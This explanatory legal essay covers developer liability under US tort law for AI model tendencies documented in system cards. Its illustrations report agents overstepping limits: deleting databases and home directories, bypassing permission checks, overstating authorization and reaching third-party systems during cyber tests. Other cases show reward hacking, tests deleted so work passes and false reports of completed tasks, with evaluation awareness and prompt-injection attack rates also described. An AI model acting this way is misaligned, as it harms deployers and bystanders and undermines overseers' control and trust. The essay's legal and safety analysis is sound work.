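# Developer Liability for Known Behavioral Tendencies of AI Models

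## What is a behavioral tendency of an AI model, and which legal claims can it support?

Developer liability for known behavioral tendencies concerns who must pay when an AI model causes harm through behavior that its developer had already observed and written down. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model. In the United States, the question falls mostly under tort law, which deals with civil wrongs outside contract, including the branch that covers defective products. Judges developed most of that law long before AI models existed, in cases about products such as cars and soda bottles, and courts are now applying it to models.

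The written record is usually a system card, a report that the developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tested behavior, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. It often discloses unwanted behavior that the developer's own testers found, sometimes with a figure for how often it occurred.

A behavioral tendency, or propensity, is a model's disposition to act in a certain way across many situations, and it is measured as a rate. It differs from a one-off error because nobody can tell from a single event whether to expect the next one in ten sessions or in ten million. It also differs from a bug, which is a mistake in code that people wrote and that an engineer can usually find and correct. A tendency comes from training, an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and no line of code contains it. A capability is what a model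 can do at all. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) must be able to delete a database before it can have a tendency to do so, but two equally skilled agents may differ greatly in how often they delete one unasked. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring propensities, draws the same distinction, attributing some failures to tendencies that distort a model's decisions rather than to a lack of ability.

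Methods for measuring propensities are still new. Standard statistical models of capability assume that the chance of success rises steadily with ability. They don't suit propensities, because an AI model can have too much or too little of one, as when an agent is useless because it asks permission for every step or dangerous because it never asks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, scores a model's responses against that interval, and uses the scores to estimate the propensity's strength. Most figures in use are cruder. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* observes, they mostly just count instances of a bias or tendency, so the rate depends heavily on which situations the testers chose.

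Three tendencies are at issue here: overeager action, reward hacking and ignoring instructions. An overeager action is a step an agent takes toward its task that nobody asked for or authorized. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete a folder of backups, or an agent that comes across a password might use it to enter a system outside its permissions. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure that scores a task without doing the task as intended, as when an agent told to make a program pass its tests rewrites the tests. The damage tends to come later, when somebody relies on work that only looks finished. Ignoring instructions means acting against something a person plainly said, such as an order to leave the live database alone. The difference between an ignored order and an overeager step may matter in court when the developer faces a claim from a deployer, the business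 that builds the model into a product or runs it for its own purposes. A deployer that forbade the act has taken the obvious precaution. If the deployer never mentioned the act, the developer can reply that the deployer should have set limits.

### An invented example

This case and its figures are invented. A developer sells access to a coding agent. The developer reports in the system card that the agent took unrequested destructive actions in 0.4% of test sessions designed to elicit them, and in 1 of 20,000 ordinary sessions. The developer's customers run 5 million sessions a month. A safer training recipe would have cut the rate of these actions by 75%, but the agent would have completed 3% fewer tasks. The agent deletes a deployer's database, which costs the deployer $400,000 and destroys records that belong to the deployer's own customers.

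The behavior is 80 times as frequent in the tempting sessions as in the ordinary ones, so anyone who quotes a rate has to say which kind of session it covers. The ordinary rate is small, but at 5 million sessions a month it produces about 250 destructive actions, or about 63 with the safer recipe. Without that recipe, a deployer that runs 1,000 sessions a month can expect one destructive action roughly every 20 months. These rates don't measure how many of the actions do serious damage, and many may be no worse than a lost temporary file.

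### The claims

Negligence is generally the default claim. The claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable developer would have done, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. What the developer knew directly affects whether it owed a duty. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let a negligence claim over a chatbot proceed because, on the facts alleged, the defendants knew of its risks, released it to the public and were in a position to control the danger. To decide whether a defendant breached its duty, many courts use the Learned Hand test. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) summarizes the test as holding a defendant liable only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm.

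Herbosch considers causation the harder part because a victim often cannot tell whether poor development caused the harm or whether even a well-made system would have done the same. He suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which the victim recovers the total harm multiplied by the probability that the defendant's fault caused it. In the invented case, if the safer recipe would have prevented three in four such deletions, and nothing sets this one apart from the rest, there is a 75% chance that it would have prevented this one. That meets the ordinary standard of proof, "more likely than not", so the deployer proves causation and may claim the full $400,000. Under loss of chance, it would get $300,000. If the recipe had cut the rate by only 40%, the deployer would get nothing under the ordinary standard and $160,000 under loss of chance. A published rate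 makes this calculation possible, though courts are often wary of purely statistical proof.

Negligence also leaves some harm uncompensated, because a developer that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing even if its agent deletes many databases. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

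Strict product liability is the older answer to that problem. The claimant must show that the defendant was in the business of supplying the product, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and that the defect caused injury or property damage. The defendant can be liable even if it took care and did not know of the defect. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the rule to the rise of mass production, when buyers could no longer see how goods were made, while manufacturers could test them and spread the cost of accidents through the price. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a nonbinding but influential summary of American law, adopted the rule in 1965. How strict the rule is in practice depends on the kind of defect.

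A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The claimant has to prove only the departure and the harm that followed. A model's behavioral tendencies fit this category badly because every copy of the model shares them.

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. According to Sharkey, most courts apply some form of risk-utility test, which weighs the harm a safer design would have avoided against what that design would have cost. This test reintroduces the question of whether the developer acted reasonably. Herbosch expects most claims over harmful AI outputs to be design defect claims.

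The remaining kind is failure to warn, where the claimant must show that the developer did not adequately disclose a foreseeable risk that was not obvious, and that the missing warning caused the harm. Many of these claims fail on causation. Under the Florida law that the court applied in *Garcia*, someone who never read the label, or who already knew the risk, cannot show that a better warning would have changed anything. The plaintiff adequately alleged causation by claiming that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers. In the invented case, the deployer already knew the risk if it read the system card. If it didn't read the card, the developer will question whether it would have read any other warning.

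Breach of warranty is a contract claim. Under the sales article of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has enacted, the buyer of goods must show a warranty, goods that fell short of it, a resulting loss and timely notice to the seller. An express warranty is a promise or statement of fact that formed part of the bargain. An implied warranty arises by law, and the main one is that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the developer had advertised that its agent always asks before deleting anything, the deployer would have a good express-warranty claim. The published rates weaken such a claim, because a buyer who has them can hardly say the developer promised that the agent never deletes unasked. Another obstacle is that the article covers sales of goods, and access to a model over the internet looks much like a service.

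### Who is suing

In the nineteenth century, the rule of privity confined most claims over dangerous products to people who had a contract with the seller. Sharkey credits the 1916 decision in *MacPherson v. Buick* with ending that rule. After the case, a driver or pedestrian injured by a car could sue the carmaker for negligence. Florida's Supreme Court later allowed foreseeable bystanders to bring strict liability claims too. A person therefore doesn't need a contract with the developer to bring a tort claim, but whether a contract exists still makes a big difference.

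The deployer has a contract, which gives it the clearest route to a warranty claim. But it has usually accepted the developer's terms, and it could have read the system card. Herbosch argues that people who understand a tool's risks and use it anyway should bear responsibility in proportion to how well they could judge those risks. The economic loss rule, which most states apply in some form, is another obstacle. Under this rule, a business generally cannot use tort law to recover money it lost merely because a product performed badly. It must show injury to a person or to property other than the product. Courts have not settled whether deleted data counts as such property, and the answer may determine whether the deployer can recover much of the $400,000 in tort.

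A user who is not the deployer, such as a teenager talking to a companion chatbot, typically has a contract with whoever runs the app. The user's harm may well be bodily, in which case the economic loss rule does not apply. The user may see a warning on the screen but is unlikely to have read a system card.

A bystander has no contract with the developer or the deployer, which mostly rules out a warranty claim. But the bystander also accepted no terms and never chose to run the risk. In the invented case, the deployer's customers have a contract with the deployer, but their position against the developer is the same as a bystander's. They did not choose the agent, and nobody told them its deletion rate.

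A developer may answer any of these claimants that the deployer's product did the damage and the model was only a component. In *Garcia*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida said a component maker can still be liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration created the defect. The court let the claim against Google proceed on allegations that Google had contributed technology and computing power without which the chatbot app would not exist. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, reads this as a threat of strict liability for any company that lets others build on its model. The rule is narrower than that because both grounds require a defect, but a claimant would offer a documented tendency as the defect in the component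 itself.

### Is a model a product?

Strict liability, unlike negligence, depends on whether an AI system is a product, and both sides cite *Garcia* on that question. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with the company's chatbot characters for months, died by suicide. The defendants argued that the app was a service. The Restatement that Florida follows does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, even when a video game or a Dungeons & Dragons book allegedly led someone to violence. They have split on whether software platforms are products. In 2022, a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product in a case alleging that it had distracted a driver, because the alleged defect was in the app and not in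 any idea it conveyed.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida drew the same distinction. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. Others concerned the app's design: it did not check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". It also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

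This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, where the court takes the plaintiff's facts as true, and the case settled before anyone tested them. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defense side, describes the product question as still open. The order did answer that question for the design claims, but the article is right that no court reached the merits. Goldman argues that the line itself is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and because its design is part of the company's own expression. Sharkey, by contrast, would drop the tangibility test and treat AI as a product because of the scale at which it can cause harm.

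Goldman's objection is strong for a chatbot, whose conduct consists of words that a person reads, but weaker for the coding agent. When the agent deletes a database, its command causes the harm directly, without having to persuade anyone of an idea. Under *Garcia*'s reasoning, that looks much more like the Lyft app than a Dungeons & Dragons book. Extending *Garcia* to the agent is an inference, however. Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google, in a May 2026 motion in a different suicide case, argued that the dynamic outputs of chatbots are unsuitable targets for product liability. Developers could make the same argument about an agent's commands, which are also dynamic outputs.

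More rulings should come from twelve product liability cases against OpenAI, which the National Law Review reports a California court coordinated in February 2026. In the biggest recent win for plaintiffs in a neighboring field, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for designing addictive features, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in June, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. That verdict gives limited help to plaintiffs suing AI developers because the jury found negligence, and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* treats the product question in California as still undecided.

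Legislatures could settle the matter by statute. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, in committee as of mid-November 2026, would class chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable even if they had exercised all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Providers would have a duty to prevent injury to "a user". If a coding agent counts as a chatbot, the deployer in the invented case might qualify as a user, but its customers, who never used the agent, would be less likely to qualify.

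## What have developers published about their models' tendencies?

In the invented case, the developer published two rates for its agent, one from ordinary sessions and one from sessions designed to elicit the behavior. Real developers seldom publish both. Their documents mix measured rates, accounts of single incidents, and cautions without numbers, which are not equally useful to a claimant. An expert can use a measured rate to estimate how many harmful actions to expect and how many a safer model would have avoided. An account of one incident shows that the behavior can happen and that the developer noticed it, but not how common it is. A caution that an agent may take unintended actions covers almost any accident, so it gives a deployer little reason to guard against a particular one.

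### Overeager and destructive actions

Some of the clearest figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One of its tests measures how often an agent does something destructive in a production system, meaning a live system that a business depends on. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic can cite the decline from the oldest model to the newest as progress, but a claimant harmed by Opus 4.5 can use it as evidence that a much safer agent was possible, although the comparison dates from April 2026, after Opus 4.5's release.

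A percentage means little without the number of trials behind it. Eight failures in 1,000 trials and one failure in 125 both give a rate of 0.8%, but the true rate probably lies between 0.3% and 1.6% in the first case and could be anywhere from almost zero to 4.4% in the second.

The Mythos Preview card also describes less dramatic behavior that is probably closer to what a deployer would encounter. *Reward Hacking*, a companion summary, lists cases where the model made sweeping changes when the user wanted a local fix, entered placeholder data into what looked like production systems, or deleted failing tests when it should have repaired the code. The model also sometimes justified bypassing explicit constraints by reading them very narrowly. These examples come without rates, but they show that an overeager action can be hard to distinguish from an ignored instruction, since an agent that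 reads "don't touch the live database" narrowly enough may do both at once.

Later cards describe the same tendency in vaguer terms. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", and that analysis of the model's internal workings indicated it was aware of transgressing as it did so. The word "sometimes" is too vague to use in calculating damages. The remark about awareness may be more useful to a claimant, who could argue that if Anthropic's researchers can detect such a signal inside the model, the company could have used it to stop the action. That argument would need evidence that the signal is reliable and fast enough to work in a product.

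A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties". This compares Opus 5 with earlier models, so a deployer who wants to know how often it deletes things has to find out how often its predecessors did.

OpenAI has reported that its models got worse on this measure and then improved. In the GPT-5.6 system card, it reported that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by taking unrequested actions, though absolute rates remained low. In simulated deployments, the increase included misbehavior at level 3 of OpenAI's severity scale. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as some deletions of data.

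OpenAI has explained that when a user gave GPT-5.6 full access to a computer, the model sometimes tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home directory, and then deleted the home directory. The company called this an honest mistake. The model's good intentions would count for little in a negligence claim, because the claim would concern the developer's own care, and OpenAI had already measured an increase in this kind of behavior.

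OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and workplace settings and found it "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the earlier model, to take potentially destructive actions. The examples are unauthorized transactions, lost data, excessive access and getting around controls. OpenAI made the same comparison in a separate safety overview. That wording could describe a drop of a fifth or of nine-tenths, and the difference would matter a great deal to anyone trying to show that the older model caused a loss the newer one would have avoided.

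### What one card adds about instructions and permissions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic compared the model with earlier ones in an automated audit, which puts a model through many simulated situations and scores what it does. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less than any previously released Claude model. But it was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass the need for human approval, though less willing than Mythos 5. It also accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify more readily than Opus 5 did. A single grade for "alignment" would hide these differences, and a deployer that relies on an approval step particularly needs to know how willing the model is to bypass it.

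The card also gives a figure from actual use, though only from inside Anthropic. The company's monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model launched subagents (helper agents that work under it) with permission checks switched off. All of this behavior occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and was aimed at finishing the user's task.

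A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in a single job. If a job takes 200 completions, the rate is exactly 0.01%, and the events are independent, about 2% of jobs will contain at least one event. Most of these events may be harmless. The reported rate is below 0.01% by an unstated amount, but monitoring may have missed some events. A defense lawyer will quote the rate per completion and a claimant's lawyer the rate per job, and a court would have to decide which matches the risk the deployer ran.

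By November 2026, Anthropic was testing for narrower tendencies. The outline of the Claude Mythos 5.2 card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes separate sections on impossible tasks, on escapes from the sandbox (the closed environment an agent is supposed to stay in), and on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries. Programmers everywhere download code from those registries, so that last tendency would mostly hurt bystanders. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the overall rating of misalignment risk as "low" but complains that Anthropic's ratings of this kind are ultimately "a function of vibes", since the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. In a lawsuit over a particular deletion, such a rating belongs with the general cautions.

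### Reward hacking

Reward hacking often starts in training, and the September card gives an unusually direct account of how. Some of the environments Anthropic used to train Mythos 5.1 in computer use inadvertently rewarded it for guessing credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments held out of training. In response, Anthropic audited every environment in that part of the training mix and removed the affected ones from future runs. This helps the next model but doesn't undo what a finished model has already learned.

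Anthropic flagged Mythos Preview in about 0.2% of training episodes for using information that the task had deliberately hidden. *Reward Hacking* notes that prompts asking models to avoid this did not always work, which weakens the argument that a deployer should have told the agent not to cheat.

Outside researchers have found much higher rates under some conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on a set of AI research tasks, but only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the likely reason was that the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. A deployer that lets an agent read the tests used to judge its work is closer to the conditions of the research tasks.

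An agent's behavior also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer that tests its model one agent at a time could therefore publish a rate that is accurate for single agents but far too low for a customer who runs them in teams. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit covers scenarios with several agents and very long tasks relatively thinly.

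*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes eleven cases from a live laboratory study of agents with email accounts, file systems and persistent memory. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, some trying to make them misbehave. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, took destructive actions on their own systems and in several cases reported that a task was complete when it wasn't. The study is good evidence of what can go wrong in a realistic setting, but it reports no rates, so it is poor evidence of how often these failures happen.

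### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, several tests of hacking ability harmed or endangered people who were not involved in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to third parties' systems. In each, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

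Anthropic needed two searches to find all four incidents. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but the scan missed a group of transcripts in which the model also turned out to have had internet access. After finding the fourth incident there, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter passed 9.2 million of these to Claude for review, and the wider search found no other case of similar or worse severity. Dividing four by 481 million would not give the model's rate of intrusion, because the search deliberately included huge numbers of transcripts in which no such intrusion was possible, while all four incidents came from cybersecurity tests built by a single outside partner.

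The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar problem in August. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in such tests.

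OpenAI describes two unsanctioned actions that GPT-5.6 Sol took in AISI's tests. In one, the model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside internet providers. AISI named as a possible cause that the testers had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of these incidents. It also acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught the recent cases. One was a further incident in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. The partner that found it also discovered that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit, apparently without anyone noticing. Anthropic has written more generally that reliably finding the most concerning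 behaviors before release "remains challenging". The absence of a tendency from a model's card is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Why a test rate is not a rate in use

Testers who want to study a rare behavior have to create situations that invite it, or they would wait a very long time to see it. The resulting rate is how often the model shows the behavior in those situations. The rate in ordinary use is that figure multiplied by the share of ordinary sessions in which such situations arise.

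In the invented case, destructive actions were 80 times as frequent in tempting sessions as in ordinary ones. If the agent behaves the same way whenever temptation arises and never misbehaves otherwise, about 1 in 80 ordinary sessions must contain a tempting situation. That share varies widely between customers. A deployer that uses the agent to write new code may almost never create such a situation, while one that uses it to clear out old files and databases may do so in every session. At the tempting-session rate of 0.4%, the second deployer would see four destructive actions a month if it ran 1,000 sessions a month. The average customer running the same number would see one every 20 months. The second deployer could not have properly judged its risk from either published rate alone.

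Rates also depend on how hard testers try to elicit the behavior. Anthropic's September figures illustrate this for a different tendency, susceptibility to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. On an outside benchmark, a single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. An automated attacker that made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios succeeded in 9.26% of them, and a stronger version succeeded in 56.87%. With an additional safeguard, the stronger attacker's success rate fell to 12.80%. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a picture of what real attackers can do, so a claimant would be wrong to quote 57% as the chance of a successful attack in ordinary use.

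The published rate describes a combination of models and filters sold under one name. When Fable 5.1's cyber filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through the older model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, none of which led to a successful attack. By contrast, Anthropic runs its alignment tests largely on the model itself and not on the products built around it, so the product a deployer buys may be safer or less safe than the tested model.

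Tests can also understate the danger, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would otherwise. For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model took a situation for a test and let that shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Until someone measures that effect, neither side in a lawsuit can safely assume that customers would see a behavior at the rate an audit found.

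### What the law requires developers to publish

Developers in the United States and Europe now have legal duties to publish information about their models, but these duties concern catastrophic risks much more than everyday failures such as deleted files. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that includes its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators.

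The Act narrowly defines catastrophic risk as a risk that the model will materially contribute, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An agent that destroys a $400,000 database would fall far below these thresholds. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They report critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models to a state office, not to the public. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls is a reportable incident only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so most findings in system cards would not qualify.

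New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version closely follows California's approach and leaves out the same everyday harms. It drops the original bill's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It now mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

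The European Union comes closest to naming the tendencies themselves. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to show compliance. The Code lists model propensities, along with capabilities, as a source of systemic risk. Its examples include misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance and "lawlessness". In language similar to that of negligence law, it explains lawlessness roughly as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have.

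But the provider gives the detailed account to the EU's AI Office in a confidential report. It has to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The risks that every signatory must examine are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A provider could examine its model's overeager actions thoroughly and report them to the AI Office without telling the customers who run the agent.

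Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the California Act and the European Code, and its published assessments share the laws' focus on extreme outcomes. Its redacted *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues under one heading that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". The heading is part of an argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings, which matters to anyone who would cite the word "known" to prove what the developer knew.

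Unlike drug regulators' rules for labels, the three regimes do not prescribe a standard test, a minimum number of trials or a format for the results. They also do not require a developer to publish how often its agent deletes a customer's files. The developer in the invented case could probably have left both rates out of its system card without breaking these rules.

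## Does a system card prove that the developer knew?

A developer that publishes a rate for some behavior can hardly deny knowing about the behavior. The parties are more likely to argue in court about whether the developer knew enough about the kind of harm that followed, and whether it knew early enough.

Actual knowledge is what a defendant knew, and constructive knowledge is what a reasonable defendant in its position would have known. Constructive knowledge is generally enough for negligence and failure to warn, so a developer gains little by never testing for destructive actions if a reasonable developer would have tested for them. Strict liability for a design defect formally requires neither kind of knowledge, so *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) overstates the point in claiming that product liability depends on the words "foreseeable" and "knew". Actual knowledge matters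 most when a claimant seeks punitive damages.

Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn on the job, so a safety researcher's findings count as the developer's knowledge even if the sales staff never heard of them. It is less clear what a company knows when only an AI model has reviewed the evidence. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts in a search for cybersecurity incidents. If a model doing this kind of review flagged a deletion and no employee read the alert, a claimant would have trouble proving actual knowledge. Constructive knowledge would be easier to prove, because a reasonable developer reads the alerts from its own monitoring.

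### Older cases about known dangers

Courts have long had to decide what it means to know that something tends to cause harm. Under section 23 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, in the volume on physical and emotional harm, the owner of an ordinary domestic animal becomes strictly liable for injuries it causes only after the owner knows, or has reason to know, that the animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category. The injury must also result from that tendency. An owner who knows that a dog bites is strictly liable under this rule if it bites a visitor, but not if the visitor trips over it.

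Some courts require quite specific knowledge. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (Siddoway, 2015), the Washington Court of Appeals declined to hold a ram's owner strictly liable merely because rams in general are dangerous; the owner had to know that this particular ram was dangerous. Under CACI, California's standard civil jury instructions, jurors decide whether the owner knew or had reason to know of the animal's tendencies. Minor misbehavior may not be enough. Justice Gordon found no evidence that a horse named Whiskey had a dangerous propensity, although the horse had damaged his stall by kicking at flies and sometimes stopped so abruptly that his owner slid off.

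An AI developer is in a worse position than the ram's owner because it has tested the same model that did the damage. Every copy of the model has the same tendency, so what the developer learned from one copy applies to all of them. Whiskey's record is closer to the milder findings in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, such as edits that went further than the user wanted. Those findings would be weak proof that the developer knew the model might destroy a database.

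The word "abnormal" makes the comparison difficult. If every coding agent sometimes deletes things without being asked, the tendency may be normal for the category, however much harm it does. A claimant would answer with comparative figures, such as the failure rates Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 and the much safer Mythos Preview. Another difference favors claimants, because the developer produced the model's tendencies through training, while an animal's owner usually has to accept the animal's temperament.

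An employer can be liable for keeping an employee it knows to be dangerous. In *Yunker v. Honeywell* (1993), a custodian killed a coworker. Honeywell had rehired him after he served a prison sentence for killing another coworker. The Minnesota Court of Appeals rejected the claim that Honeywell was negligent in hiring him. It let a claim for negligent retention proceed because Honeywell had kept him after learning of his threats and confrontations at work following his return.

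That reasoning suits a model that runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer decides every day whether to keep offering it, but it fits less well once customers have downloaded their own copies. An employer also judges one person's conduct, while a developer has to judge how often a model misbehaves across millions of jobs. Withdrawing the model would take a useful tool from every customer. And the model is not legally an employee. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that the law treats an AI system as property, which cannot owe duties or be a defendant.

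Negligent entrustment covers someone who lends a car to a driver known to be drunk or reckless. Section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts applies to anyone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. A system card does little to prove this knowledge, because it describes the model and not the user. Better evidence would be account records showing that the developer knew a particular customer ran the agent on live systems with permission checks switched off, and kept serving that customer. Section 390 is about entrusting things to people, so it does not readily cover a deployer that gives an unreliable model the password to a database.

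### Getting the card before a jury

Hearsay rules normally exclude an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it, and neither is a statement by the party's employee about a matter within the employee's job. State courts have similar rules. The deployer in the invented case could therefore use the developer's system card, blog posts and engineers' messages to one another as evidence. The developer could still dispute them, for example by calling a witness to explain that the 0.4% came from a faulty test.

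The rule only helps the opposing party. The developer cannot use it to introduce its own card as proof that the ordinary rate is 1 in 20,000. To prove that, it would probably have to call the researchers who ran the tests. But if the deployer shows the jury only the more alarming figure, Rule 106 lets the developer add the rest of the passage when fairness requires it.

A report by an outside evaluator such as METR counts as the developer's statement only if the developer adopts it. Even without adoption, a claimant can offer the report to show that the developer had notice of a problem. For that purpose, the developer must have received the report before the harm occurred, but the evaluator need not have been right.

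### Does a later card count as a fix?

Under Rule 407, a claimant can't prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by showing that the defendant later took a step that would have made the accident less likely. Otherwise, a company might put off repairs for fear that they would look like an admission of fault. A court may still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

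A patch, a new filter, a retrained model or a new warning would normally count as such a step. A card that only reports test results probably wouldn't. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit distinguished a manufacturer's tests after a crash, which the jury could hear about, from the measures it took in response. By the same reasoning, a court might admit a later card's measurements of the old model and exclude its description of the new safeguards. A sentence that compares the two models, like OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, would be harder to divide because it does both.

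The rule also covers only steps taken after the harm. Anthropic published its figures for Mythos Preview in April 2026. If Opus 4.5 had destroyed a customer's database in February, Anthropic could argue that the newer model was a later fix, but that argument would fail if the loss had happened in June. The result may also depend on where the case is heard, since California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims.

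A later system card, even if admissible, is poor proof of what the developer knew earlier, but it can help prove constructive knowledge. If a routine test in September found a tendency that had been in the model since March, the claimant can argue that the developer should have run the test in March.

### Reaching the internal records

The published card is a summary, and most of the evidence behind it stays inside the company. In a federal lawsuit, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows each side to demand relevant, unprivileged material if the demand is proportionate to the case. That would ordinarily include test results, scoring instructions and discussions about whether to release the model. It probably wouldn't include all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widened search, though a court might order a sample.

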